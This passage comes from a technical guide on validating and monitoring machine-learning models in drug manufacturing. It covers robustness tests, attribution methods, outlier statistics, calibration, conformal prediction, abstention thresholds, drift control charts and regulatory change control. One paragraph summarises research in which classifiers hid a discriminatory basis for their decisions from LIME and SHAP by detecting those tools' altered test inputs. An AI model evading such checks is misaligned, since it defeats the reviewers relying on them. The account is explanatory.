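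Clause 7.4 requires the company to keep the test records and data and, where relevant, the physical vials. ISPE would delete most of this list because methods of keeping records change quickly. That is a fair point about files, but only the vials can settle a later dispute about a label, and the company may need them for a retest after a change. Vials don't last forever because particles can stick to the glass, and Posset and colleagues advise checking kits at least every six months.

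### Robustness tests

A model can pass the main test and still depend on conditions that won't last. Robustness tests change one condition at a time to find where the model starts to fail. The draft doesn't prescribe these tests individually, but clause 5.1's requirement to cover rare variations implies many of them.

The limits for lighting should come from the range that the plant allows. If technicians replace a lamp once it falls to 80% of its original brightness, the team can inspect the same vials at 100%, 90%, 80% and, for margin, 75%. The model should meet its normal sensitivity limit at every level down to 80%. A rule such as "no more than two points worse" is weaker, because a model that barely passed under a new lamp could fall below the human baseline and still pass.

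Using the same vials at each brightness makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the model catches ten defective vials only under the new lamp and one only under the dim lamp. If dimming had no effect, a split of 10 to 1 or more in that direction would occur only about 0.6% of the time (12/2¹¹). Vials with the same result under both lamps don't affect this calculation.

To test the model's response to noise, the team can measure how much the camera's readings vary when it is warm and near the end of its service life, then add that much noise to the test images. This does not replace adversarial tests. To test the model on new materials, the team can keep entire lots of glass and stoppers out of training and use them only for testing.

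Holding out a whole site or season is a harder test, because many things change together. A team with three sites can train on two, test on the third and repeat this until each site has been the test site. With this test, Bhandari's client would have discovered before use that its deviation tool failed at the packaging site. But three sites give only three results, however many vials each supplies. If the sensitivities are 99%, 99% and 93%, the company has little basis for predicting the sensitivity at a fourth site. The team also trains a different model in each round, so this test belongs in development, and the final model still needs its own acceptance test.

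Robustness tests need a separate limit for sensitivity because a model can miss more defects while rejecting fewer good units, as most of Mahmood and colleagues' networks did on the new product.

### What the model relied on

A model can give the right answer by relying on an irrelevant feature, then fail when that feature is absent. Clause 8.1 requires the system to record which features of the test data contributed to each decision. Under clause 8.2, the company reviews those features before it approves the results. Where applicable, the draft calls for feature attribution techniques such as SHAP or LIME, or heat maps.

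SHAP divides a prediction among its features. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a vial's defect score is 0.10 with no bright line in the glass and no dent in the cap, 0.30 with only the line, 0.20 with only the dent, and 0.90 with both. The line adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The dent adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.80.

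LIME instead makes many altered copies of an image, for example by hiding different patches, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these scores, giving the most weight to copies closest to the original. A patch with a large coefficient had a strong influence on the model's decision about the image.

These methods can expose a model that relies on the laboratory tray or, like Takeda's antibody model, on an unrelated substance. LEO Pharma did a similar check by hand during its Knapp test. Its product contained harmless bubbles, so staff looked at the saved images to see whether the machine had rejected each vial for its particle or for a bubble. If a machine rejects the right vials because of bubbles, its detection rate won't last. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences to check, which is a good reason to automate the work.

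An explanation of a model's output can look convincing and be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image networks with random ones. Some heat-map methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps mostly showed edges in the picture and little of what the network had learned. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race without LIME or SHAP revealing it. Both methods test a model on artificially altered inputs, which the classifiers detected and handled differently.

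Neither experiment used drug images, and a manufacturer has little reason to build a model that deceives its own tests. The heat-map result is more worrying for a factory, because a map that highlights edges will often highlight a crack whether or not the model used the crack in its decision. A reviewer can check by editing the crack out of the image. If the model still rejects the vial, the crack was not what caused the rejection. The team can also photograph the same good vial on the line and on the laboratory tray and compare the scores, which should barely differ.

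## Checking each input and withholding unreliable answers

An acceptance test covers only the inputs that the company thought to include. In production, a model also receives others, such as a spectrum taken through a dirty window or a picture with a technician's glove in it, and still returns a result. The three-wavelength blend model described earlier multiplies each absorbance by a fixed coefficient and adds 30. If the blender is nearly empty and the probe records (0.50, 0.20, 0.20), the model returns 30 + 100 − 10 − 20 = 100, a perfect drug content, even though there is almost no blend to measure. Similarly, an image classifier whose only outputs are "good" and "defective" assigns one of them even when the picture shows neither.

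A plant can avoid relying on unreliable answers by checking each input before it uses the model's answer. In its *Guideline on the use of Near Infrared Spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry*, EMA already asks companies to test whether each spectrum falls within the range for which they calibrated and validated the model, and calls it "poor scientific practice" to apply the model to a spectrum outside that range. FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) likewise includes the ability to reject outliers in method validation.

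### Two checks for a spectrum

A PLS model reduces each spectrum to a few latent variables, and the spectrum's value on each of them is its score. Hotelling's T² measures how far the scores are from the centre of the calibration data. *A voltammetric method coupled with chemometrics*, which describes an assay of three Parkinson's drugs, calculates it by dividing each squared score by that score's variance and adding up the results:

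T² = t₁²/s₁² + t₂²/s₂² + … + tₖ²/sₖ²

Here t₁ is the score on the first latent variable and s₁ is the standard deviation of that score in the calibration set.

Software can also reconstruct an approximate spectrum from the scores. Q is the sum of the squared differences between the real spectrum and this reconstruction, so it measures the part that the model cannot reproduce. *Process Monitoring of Moisture Content and Mass Transfer Rate* uses Q to find the end of drying in a fluidised bed. Its model comes from spectra of material that had finished drying, so Q drops below a limit once the new material's spectrum resembles them.

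A made-up model with three wavelengths shows why a plant needs to check both T² and Q. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between a new spectrum and the calibration average. One latent variable follows the drug, with t₁ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ and a standard deviation of 0.02. The other follows moisture, with t₂ = d₃ and a standard deviation of 0.01. The predicted drug content is 100 + 100t₁. The limit for T² is 6, and about 95% of ordinary spectra fall below it. The limit for Q is 0.0001.

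| What happened | (d₁, d₂, d₃) | T² | Q | Predicted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wet granules | (0, 0, 0.05) | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong filler | (−0.04, 0.03, 0) | 0 | 0.0025 | 100% |
| New lactose, true content 99% | (0.012, 0.016, 0) | 1 | 0 | 102% |

The predicted drug content looks ideal for both the wet granules and the wrong filler. T² flags the wet granules because moisture is five standard deviations above its average, but Q does not, since the model can reproduce the effect of moisture perfectly. The wrong filler changes the spectrum in a way that neither latent variable describes, so Q flags it, but T² does not because both scores are zero.

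Neither check flags the new lactose. Before the plant changed supplier, a blend with this spectrum contained 102% of the target, and now it contains 99%. T² and Q depend only on the spectrum, so they can't distinguish the old blend from the new one, and neither can any other check that uses only the input. Detecting this kind of concept drift requires comparing the model's answers with a reference test. An attacker who knows the latent variables can also design a change that stays within both limits.

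### How well the checks work on real spectra

*Investigation of Direct Model Transferability Using Miniature Near-Infrared Spectrometers* applied models for three drugs to spectra from other spectrometers of the same kind. Most of the new spectra had T² and Q values close to those from the original instrument, and the predictions were about as accurate. The study attributes clearly inaccurate predictions for one aspirin sample to its high values on both measures. One sample is little evidence, but the checks are meant to catch this kind of error.

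Bubbles are another useful test because they leave the chemistry unchanged. In *Partial Least Squares, Experimental Design, and Near-Infrared Spectrophotometry*, researchers measuring nitric acid deliberately put bubbles into some samples. The spectra became much weaker and T² rose above its limit, but the curves kept their normal shape, so an operator glancing at them might not have noticed the change.

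Q also works for soft sensors, since it rises when readings stop moving together as usual. *Automated multivariate analysis of multi-sensor data submitted online* gives the example of one redundant sensor whose readings differ from the others. The software can show how much each variable contributed to Q, which helps staff find the faulty probe.

### False alarms and flagged samples

A probe that scans every 10 seconds takes 8,640 spectra a day. A limit that 95% of ordinary spectra pass would therefore cause about 430 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them. A 99.9% limit would cause about nine. The plant could also wait for three flagged spectra in a row before acting. On the tablet line described earlier, the third comes 20 seconds after the first, and powder takes 60 seconds to reach the reject gate, so there is still time to divert it.

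The usual formulas for these limits assume that the data follow a bell curve. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an alternative without this assumption. The software ranks the new Q value among those of n ordinary spectra that were not used to fit the model. If m of those values are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is (m + 1)/(n + 1), and a small p-value means that the new spectrum is unusual. With 99 stored spectra, the p-value can't go below 0.01. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 spectra therefore requires at least 999 stored spectra.

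A flagged spectrum doesn't mean that the product is bad. ASTM, a standards organisation, notes that these tests can't show whether the sample or the instrument is the cause. EMA wants companies to examine an unusual sample with the reference method. If it is genuine, they can add it to the calibration library and revalidate the model. EMA says that a result outside the specification, even from an ordinary spectrum, should always lead to an investigation rather than an immediate switch to the reference method. Otherwise, a plant could accept every pass from the model and use the laboratory only after a fail.

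### What a confidence score means

T² and Q suit models with a few latent variables. Image classifiers usually give a confidence score instead, which estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence should be correct.

To measure calibration, a team groups test results by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a model classifies 800 vials with an average confidence of 99% and gets 98% of them right, then classifies another 200 with an average confidence of 80% and gets 65% right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 percentage points. About four-fifths of that error comes from the uncertain vials, for which the confidence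 score matters most.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, a model that gives every vial a 99.9% probability of being good is perfectly calibrated but never detects a defect. ISPE suggests the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. This model scores 0.001, nearly as good as a perfect model's 0. When defects are rare, a company therefore has to check calibration separately on the defective vials.

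### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A typical network calculates a total, z, from the features it finds and converts z to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A z of 3 gives 95% confidence that a vial is good. If shinier glass doubles every feature's value, z becomes 6 and the confidence rises to 99.8%, although the vial is now less like anything in the training data. This confidence depends on how far the vial is from the border between good and defective, and a strange vial can be far from it. Developers can reduce a network's overconfidence by dividing z by a constant fitted to validation data, but the constant suits only the conditions in which they collected those data.

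Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, measured this effect on an industrial test rig where 16 sensors identified six gases over 36 months. They trained seven kinds of model on half the data from the first ten months, and all seven were well calibrated on the other half. Over the next 26 months, as the sensors aged and conditions changed, accuracy fell sharply for every model and calibration became much worse.

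Random forests kept the best calibration. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees (100 in this experiment), and the trees tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the model's confidence. This is a good reason to consider random forests for sensor data, though the experiment did not involve images or drugs. Good calibration in the acceptance test is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated after a lamp or a supplier changes.

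### The clauses on confidence in the draft Annex 22

PIC/S clause 9.1 requires the system, where applicable, to log the model's confidence score for each outcome during testing. Clause 9.2 requires an appropriate confidence threshold, so that the model makes predictions or classifications "only when suitable". If confidence is very low, the company should consider whether the model should mark the case as "undecided". Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online that the threshold determines which cases reach a person.

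The clauses are sensible but incomplete. They don't require companies to check that confidence scores are calibrated, so answers could meet a 95% threshold and be right only 80% of the time. They also don't require a check on each input. Clause 10.4 says companies should regularly monitor whether inputs are still within the intended range, which is weaker than EMA's existing advice for near-infrared methods. A model could therefore give a wrong answer about an unusual vial with high confidence and still satisfy clause 9.2.

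The draft also doesn't specify how to count undecided cases in the acceptance test. Suppose a model rejects 270 of 300 defective vials, accepts 10 and marks 20 as undecided. Its sensitivity is 90% if the company counts every defective vial, but 96.4% if it leaves out the undecided ones. A company should set the counting method in the test plan and report how many vials were rejected, accepted and undecided, because otherwise a model could meet almost any acceptance limit by marking the hard cases as undecided.

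ISPE finds clause 9.1 ambiguous because a classification is also a prediction, and proposes limiting the clause to classification models. That would exempt models that estimate drug content. Such models rarely have a confidence score, but they can give a range for each estimate, which is equally worth logging.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range with a stated error rate around each new prediction. A team runs the model on n samples that were not used in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate α, the team takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The range for each later prediction extends that far above and below it.

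With 99 blends and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 percentage points, a prediction of 97% becomes a range of 95.8 to 98.2%. This range is within the limits of 95 to 105%, so the blend can go on to the press. A prediction of 96% becomes 94.8 to 97.2%, which extends below the lower limit, so the blend goes to the laboratory. For accept-or-reject models, the method returns every answer that it can't rule out, and a vial that gets both answers is undecided.

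The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new blend comes from the same process as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any pattern of errors, but only if the new blend is interchangeable with the old ones. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring* compares this assumption to a stable process that is under control.

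Drift breaks the assumption. In the earlier example, the second supplier's lactose raised every prediction by 2.4 points. If the errors previously followed a bell curve centred on zero, a range of ±1.2 points would now contain the true value about 5% of the time instead of 90%. The range would be as narrow as before, so the operator would see no sign of the change on the screen.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two partial remedies. When only the inputs have changed, a team can give more weight to calibration samples that resemble the new ones, such as wet granules in a humid summer. This doesn't help with the lactose, because the relation between spectrum and drug content has changed as well. When conditions change gradually, the team can give more weight to recent samples, which it needs recent reference tests to supply. The stated error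 rate then holds only approximately, and the approximation worsens as the drift grows.

Even without drift, the guarantee holds only on average across all blends. A method can cover 92% of ordinary blends and only 52% of a rare kind that makes up 5% of production, and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating each subgroup separately fixes this if the plant has enough samples of the rare kind.

### Results from soil and semiconductor materials

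No drug maker appears to have published how reliable such ranges are on a running production line, so the best recent evidence comes from other fields. In December 2025, *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation for Soil Organic Carbon from Raman Spectra* compared several ways for neural networks to estimate their own uncertainty. Some of the resulting ranges fell short of their intended coverage (the share of true values inside the range) by 22 to 50%. After conformal correction, all the ranges reached their intended coverage. A drug company that buys a Raman model with built-in error bars should therefore test the error bars as well as the predictions.

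In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,200 batches of a chemical that Merck KGaA's electronics business made over five years. They used a random forest to predict a quality measurement for each batch from data such as the properties of its raw materials. They wanted to identify in advance the batches that would fall outside the control limits, which are the company's internal warning limits. The predictions alone identified 1.9% of these batches. Flagging every batch whose 90% prediction range crossed a limit identified over 80%.

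That is a large gain, but the paper does not report how many good batches the wider criterion flagged, and a rule that flagged every batch would find all the bad ones. With frequent retraining, the ranges were about half as wide as the gap between the control limits. At that width, the criterion would flag any batch predicted outside the middle half of the gap.

The study's 90% guarantee is an average across batches. Coverage was above 90% for typical batches but below it near the control limits, especially the upper one, where the model's errors were largest. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is an unmeasured influence on quality. The lower coverage near the limits is why a 90% range caught only about 80% of the bad batches. Drift reduced coverage further unless the team kept retraining the model. A drug plant with a static model can't retrain every few batches, so it should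 expect its ranges to become unreliable sooner.

### Choosing a threshold

Abstention, a model's refusal to decide a case, is worthwhile only if the person or test that takes over does better. In the table's example, a batch of 50,000 vials contains 50 defective ones, and the model misses five of them. The example assumes that people detect 88% of the defective vials they see and take 12.5 seconds per vial, the pace of the hospital technicians in Lyon. The other figures are invented.

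| Share sent to people | Hours of inspection | Defective vials sent that the model would have accepted | Defective vials sent that it would have rejected | Defective vials missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 8.7 | 4 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 34.7 | 4 | 30 | 5.1 |

Sending 1% of the vials to people takes less than two hours of work and avoids two of the five misses. Sending 5% takes five times as much work and gives a slightly worse result, because people now see 15 defective vials that the model would have rejected correctly, and they let some through. At 20%, the review no longer reduces the number of misses. One defective vial doesn't reach a person at any of these thresholds, because the model classifies it as good with high confidence.

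The plant can avoid most of this harm by having people inspect only the uncertain vials that the model would accept, and still ejecting those it would reject. At the 5% threshold, this would cut the misses to about 1.5, but the plant would throw away good vials that a person could have saved. That is probably the right choice for a cheap product, while for an expensive one the company might pay for two independent inspections of each uncertain vial.

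### When a fifth of the line becomes undecided

A threshold that works well on ordinary days can overwhelm the staff after a process change. On a line running 300 vials a minute, a model that is unsure about 1% of them sends 180 an hour to manual inspection, and one person can inspect 288 an hour. If a new lot of glass made the model unsure about a fifth of the vials, it would send 3,600 an hour, which would take 13 inspectors. With only one, the backlog would grow by about 3,300 vials an hour.

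The confidence threshold should be under change control, like the model itself, so that a shift supervisor can't lower it to clear a backlog of undecided vials. If staff cut the threshold from 95% to 80% and the undecided share returns to 1%, the model is again deciding almost every vial, but using confidence scores that nobody has tested on the new glass.

It is better to treat the surge as one event with one cause. The plant could set a limit in advance, such as 3% undecided in any ten minutes, which is 90 of the 3,000 vials inspected. On an ordinary day, about 30 would be undecided, and chance alone would rarely push that above 50, so 90 almost certainly means something has changed. The line then stops or sends its vials to labelled containers, and staff look at a few dozen undecided vials to find out what they have in common. The sealed vials can wait while the company decides whether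 to inspect them all by hand or retest the model on the new glass.

Spectroscopic models also need a fallback plan. EMA advises companies to suspend a near-infrared method while they update it and to continue production with the reference test or another registered test. FDA recommends preparing for equipment failure during a run, especially when the plant relies on the measurement to meet a GMP requirement. Either plan requires a laboratory with enough spare capacity to take over the testing, and a plant that closed its laboratory bench when it installed the model would have to stop production.

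## Monitoring, retraining and change control in operation

A plant has to compare the model's predictions with laboratory results over many days to find an error that the T² and Q checks miss, such as the one caused by the new lactose. Someone then has to find the cause, correct the model and perhaps ask a regulator for permission to use the new version.

### What a plant can watch

Staff can follow four things while a model is in use.

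| What staff watch | When they know | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as spectra or image brightness | Within minutes | A new relation between the input and the correct answer |
| Outputs, such as the reject rate | Minutes to weeks | Errors that leave the overall pattern unchanged |
| Abstentions | Within minutes | Confident mistakes |
| Errors against a reference test | Hours to weeks | Errors on units that nobody tested |

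Only the reference test measures accuracy directly, but it covers very few units. The probe on the tablet line produces 8,640 estimates a day, while the laboratory might test one sample. Staff should choose that sample at random. If they send only blends that the model rejected, they will miss any underdosed blend that it accepted.

Outputs are easy to collect, but a change in them can have more than one cause. If the reject rate on a vial line doubles, the glass may be worse or the lamp may be dimmer. Output trends are still worth plotting separately for each site, product and machine. The company with the faulty deviation tool, described in Pharmaceutical Online, noticed the error only when it compared several months of grades.

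In vial inspection, real defects are too rare to track the machine's sensitivity during production. A plant can instead send a small kit of known defective vials through the machine every morning. If the machine normally detects 99% of them, it will miss at least one vial in a kit of 20 on about 18% of mornings (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a dim lamp cuts the detection rate to 90%, that rises to about 88% of mornings. The kit is a good test of the lamp and camera, but it can't show whether the machine misses defects unlike those in the kit.

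### The operation clauses in the draft Annex 22

Section 10 of the PIC/S draft contains five clauses on models in use. Under clause 10.1, the company must put the model, the computer system around it and the whole process under change control before the model goes into use. It must document any later change to these and decide whether to retest the model. It must fully justify any decision not to retest, so retesting is in effect the default.

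The clause also covers changes to the physical objects the model uses as input. A new lactose supplier or a new type of glass vial therefore calls for an assessment, even if the software is unchanged. This is probably the most useful provision in the section, because the purchasing department may consider two suppliers' materials equivalent and not think to tell the people responsible for the model.

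Clause 10.2, on configuration control, requires measures to detect unauthorised changes, such as the hashes described earlier. Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of the model's performance, using its defined metrics, to detect changes in the system such as deteriorating lighting. Clause 10.4 requires regular checks that inputs remain within the intended range, with defined metrics for drift. Clause 10.5 covers models that the company has tested less thoroughly because they advise a person. The company must keep records of this work, and for a critical process it may have to review or test every output.

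The draft doesn't specify how often to monitor, how large a drift matters or what to do after an alarm. Clause 10.3 also doesn't explain where to get the correct answers needed to calculate sensitivity. A company could monitor only its inputs and claim to comply. Adding one sentence that requires periodic reference tests, where such tests exist, would close this gap.

ISPE proposes removing the procedural parts of clause 10.1 and merging clauses 10.3 and 10.4, so that companies would monitor performance continually but inputs only "where appropriate". This would shorten the text, but inputs are among the fastest signals a plant has, and it is hard to think of a critical model for which monitoring them would be inappropriate. ISPE's comment on clause 10.5 makes a stronger case, arguing that automated monitoring could flag unusual results for experts, so that they would not have to check every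 output. People approved every output of the deviation tool, but a simple automatic count of grades by site would have served the company better.

### Comparing recent inputs with the calibration data

The simplest way to measure input drift is to compare one quantity at a time, such as the moisture score from the blend model. For any value v, let F(v) be the share of calibration spectra with a score of v or less, and let G(v) be the same share for recent spectra. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

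D = maxᵥ |F(v) − G(v)|

Suppose 90% of the calibration spectra have a moisture score of 0.01 or less, but only 65% of last week's do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is then at least 0.25. With n calibration spectra and m recent ones, D would exceed about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) by chance only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.105 for 1,000 calibration spectra and 200 recent ones. D is well above it, so the granules have almost certainly become wetter.

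The limit assumes that the spectra are independent. Spectra taken 10 seconds apart are nearly identical, so a plant that uses them all will get far too many alarms. Even if the spectra were independent, having 8,640 in each of the two samples would lower the limit to about 0.02, and the test would flag differences too small to affect any tablet. It is better to use spectra taken further apart, such as one an hour, and to set the alarm limit from the values of D in past weeks when the model is known to have worked well.

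Comparing one quantity at a time can miss a change in how several quantities vary together. Principal component analysis helps by reducing many measurements to a few weighted sums, much as PLS does but without using the laboratory value. Gao and colleagues used it on the raw-material data for their semiconductor chemical. Batches from before and after one supplier moved production to a different site formed two clearly separate clusters, although the material was supposedly equivalent. The team also split more than 40 months of data into eight consecutive blocks. The later distributions gradually moved away from the long-term average, with no obvious change on any single date.

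An alarm on the inputs does not show whether the model's estimates are wrong. For that, the plant needs reference tests.

### A control chart of model minus reference

Let eₜ be the model's estimate on day t minus the laboratory result for the same sample. If the model has no bias, eₜ varies around zero with a standard deviation σ, which includes the laboratory's own error. The traditional control chart raises an alarm when a single difference is more than 3σ from zero. If σ is 0.5 percentage points, the threshold is 1.5 percentage points.

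Suppose powder builds up on the probe window and adds a constant bias of 0.5 points, equal to one standard deviation. A high-side alarm then requires a random error of more than two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.28%. A low-side alarm is almost impossible, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.0228 ≈ 44 tests. Without any bias, the probability of an alarm is 0.27% per test, so false alarms occur about once in 370 tests. A table published by SAS, a statistical software company, gives these averages as 43.89 and 370.40 tests.

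The three-sigma chart is slow because it ignores all earlier results. Ten differences in a row of about +0.5 points are strong evidence of a bias, but none of them alone is unusual. An exponentially weighted moving average uses this evidence:

zₜ = k·eₜ + (1 − k)·zₜ₋₁

The average starts at zero, and k sets the weight of the newest result. With k = 0.2, the latest difference counts for 20%, the one before it for 16%, and so on. The alarm limits are

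±L·σ·√(k/(2 − k)),

where L sets the false-alarm rate. With k = 0.2, the square root is exactly one third. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, give L = 2.962 for one false alarm in 500 tests, so the limits are ±0.99σ, or about ±0.49 points. With a bias of 0.5 points, the average is expected to reach 0.34 after five tests and 0.45 after ten, and random variation usually carries it over the limit at around that time.

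The exact delay has no simple formula because successive averages share most of their data. Lucas and Saccucci divided the range between the limits into many small intervals and calculated the chance that the average would move from one to another at each test. The table combines their results with those from SAS.

| Bias | Three-sigma chart: average tests to an alarm | Weighted average, k = 0.2: average tests to an alarm |
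|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 500 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 42 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.5 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 |

With one reference test a day, the weighted average detects the one-sigma bias in about 10.5 days, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and gives fewer false alarms. Widening the three-sigma chart's limits to 3.09σ gives it the same false-alarm rate, one in 500 tests, but increases its delay to 54.6 days. A line that makes 100,000 tablets an hour around the clock produces about 80 million more tablets in 44 days than in 10.5.

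These are averages, and the delay on the three-sigma chart varies widely, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 100 days to detect the bias (0.9772¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). The two charts detect large errors about equally fast. The new lactose raised the estimates by 2.4 points, or 4.8σ, and a three-sigma chart would usually detect that at the first test. Lucas and Saccucci also describe a combination of both charts, which suits a plant that needs to detect both sudden and slow changes.

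A plant with nine models on separate weighted charts would have a false alarm about every 56 days, even though the false-alarm rates look acceptable for one model. The rates also depend on the differences being independent and normally distributed, with a known σ. If the laboratory uses the same slightly wrong standard solution for a week, all seven differences shift together and the chart may wrongly indicate a fault in the model. The detection delay is counted in tests, so a plant that tests once a week would need about ten weeks to find the same bias.

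For models that give a range with each estimate, Gao and colleagues suggest tracking the share of recent reference results that fall inside the model's 90% ranges and raising an alarm when it drops below 90%. That threshold would be too sensitive for a short record. With 50 recent results, a healthy model's share would be below 90% about 38% of the time by chance. An alarm at 12 or more results outside their ranges would be more practical, since a healthy model has only about a 0.3% chance of that in any given 50.

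### Models that nobody updates

Jourdan and colleagues' 2021 gas-sensor benchmark is an early measurement of how models age. Accuracy fell over time for every type of model, from single decision trees to groups of neural networks. All had looked reliable in testing because the team had drawn the training and validation data at random from the same ten months. The random forest's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a plant could use its average confidence as a warning that needs no reference tests. Confidence fell in this way for only some of the other models. The team didn't test retraining.

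Gao and colleagues compared a model that was never retrained with versions retrained every 100 batches and every five batches. The factory made three or four batches a week, so these intervals were roughly seven months and ten days. Without retraining, many errors were larger than the distance between the control limits. Retraining every 100 batches helped only slightly. Retraining every five batches cut the number of out-of-range predictions by about 80%, both after the supplier's move and during gradual drift.

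In the paper's wider comparison of training methods, retraining every five batches had a smaller benefit. It reduced the number of errors larger than half the control range by 25 to 30% after the sudden change and by 10 to 15% during gradual drift. These figures are probably the better guide, because they cover more than one way of retraining. Retraining helped in both sets of results, but a drug maker shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

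Retraining sometimes made the model worse. When the team retrained it every 100 batches using only the latest 100, some types of error were up to 40% more common during gradual drift than with no retraining. A short window excludes outdated data, such as batches from a supplier that no longer exists, but it also excludes data that is still useful, such as batches made in last summer's humidity. Keeping all the old data gave steadier results during gradual drift.

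The team prefers retraining on a fixed schedule to retraining after an alarm, because an error-based alarm comes only after the model has made bad predictions. This is a good argument in a plant that can replace a model every ten days, but an update takes much longer in drug manufacturing.

### From the alarm to a new version

If the weighted average on the tablet line crosses its upper limit, the first priority is to protect the product. The plant switches to its fallback method, and the quality unit reviews the batches made since the bias probably began. If the model's estimates have been 0.5 points too high, the batches of most concern are those estimated at 95.0 to 95.5%, because their true content may have been below the 95.0% limit.

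Staff then have to find out whether the model or the process is at fault. Feeder weights help because they depend on neither the probe nor the laboratory.

| Model's estimate | Laboratory result | Feeder weights | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Normal | The model or the probe |
| High | High | High | The process; the model is right |
| Normal | Low | Low | The process, and the model fails to detect it |
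| Normal | Low | Normal | A weak lot of drug, uneven powder or a laboratory error |

Retraining makes sense when the change is legitimate and lasting, such as an approved new lactose. If a feeder is worn or a window is dirty, the plant should repair the feeder or clean the window instead. A model retrained on spectra taken through a dirty window would be wrong again once the window was clean.

Routine production can't supply all the samples the team needs for the new lactose, because production blends are all close to 100% of the target. They can show that the model reads too high, but not how the new spectra change with drug content. The team therefore prepares special blends, for example at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110%, and has the laboratory measure them. It fits a new version of the model to the old and new data together, then retests it on fresh samples of both kinds of lactose, since an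 update that corrects the results for one supplier's lactose can worsen them for the other's.

Before the new version controls anything, the plant can run it alongside the old one for a few batches and compare their outputs. The plant should keep the old version, with its software and settings, and record which version assessed each batch, because investigators may need to recalculate a result two years later. The old version can also serve as a fallback, but only with materials for which it still works.

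A new model version deserves closer monitoring in its first days. Lucas and Saccucci recommend running two weighted averages then, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. In their example of a process that was off target from the start, this raised an alarm at the third observation instead of the sixth.

### Nine models at Vertex

The most detailed public account of this work is Spectroscopy's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (2023), written by a scientist at Vertex, whose near-infrared methods appeared earlier. It describes nine near-infrared models that measure and classify the content of the three drugs in Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis medicine. The models work alongside the feeders' scales, which enforce limits of 90 to 110%. The models give a warning outside 95 to 105%.

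Vertex produces diagnostics and trend reports for each batch, runs a parallel comparison test every year and reviews the models in an annual product report. If a spectrum fits a model poorly or lies too far from the calibration data, the system withholds the result and alerts the operator. Before installing a new version of a model, Vertex tests it on laboratory-analysed samples that were not used to build it, then on hundreds more samples, and finally on all earlier production data (tens of thousands of spectra).

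According to *Spectroscopy*, a typical model update can take up to two months. One update took five weeks. During trial runs, the model had flagged blends that the laboratory found to be within specification, because the calibration samples had not varied enough, so the team added samples and adjusted the wavelength range. Another update followed a move to a contract manufacturer, whose equipment the original calibration had not covered. The team added samples from both production lines.

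Vertex started production in mid-2019 with three sets of models. By March 2023, it had updated two of the sets and was still using the third in its original form. This is useful but limited evidence that a static model can last for years in a well-controlled process. It covers only one product, and Vertex published no error rates and chose which examples to describe.

A two-month update is also much slower than the schedule in the semiconductor study. At three or four batches a week, a drug maker would produce about 30 batches in that time. If its model drifted as much as the one in that study, the usual update process would be too slow, and the company would have to build a more robust model or rely more on other tests.

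### Which changes need approval

If a model is part of the control method in a medicine's approved application, changing the model can require a change to the approval. A model that only predicts when a pump needs maintenance is normally not in the application, so the company manages changes to it through its own change control.

For models in the application, the regulatory route for a change depends on how much it could affect quality. *Quality & Regulatory Solutions for PAT in Continuous Manufacturing* (Dahlgren, Macias and colleagues, 2020) explains that the FDA must approve major changes in advance, while for moderate ones the company files a notice and waits 30 days. In Europe, regulators must also accept some changes to the scope of a near-infrared method before the company can use the new version. For spectroscopic models, adding samples or changing the wavelength range or pre-processing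 may require a notice to the regulator, while a new algorithm or measuring technology needs prior approval. All of Vertex's updates for Trikafta needed only a notice afterwards.

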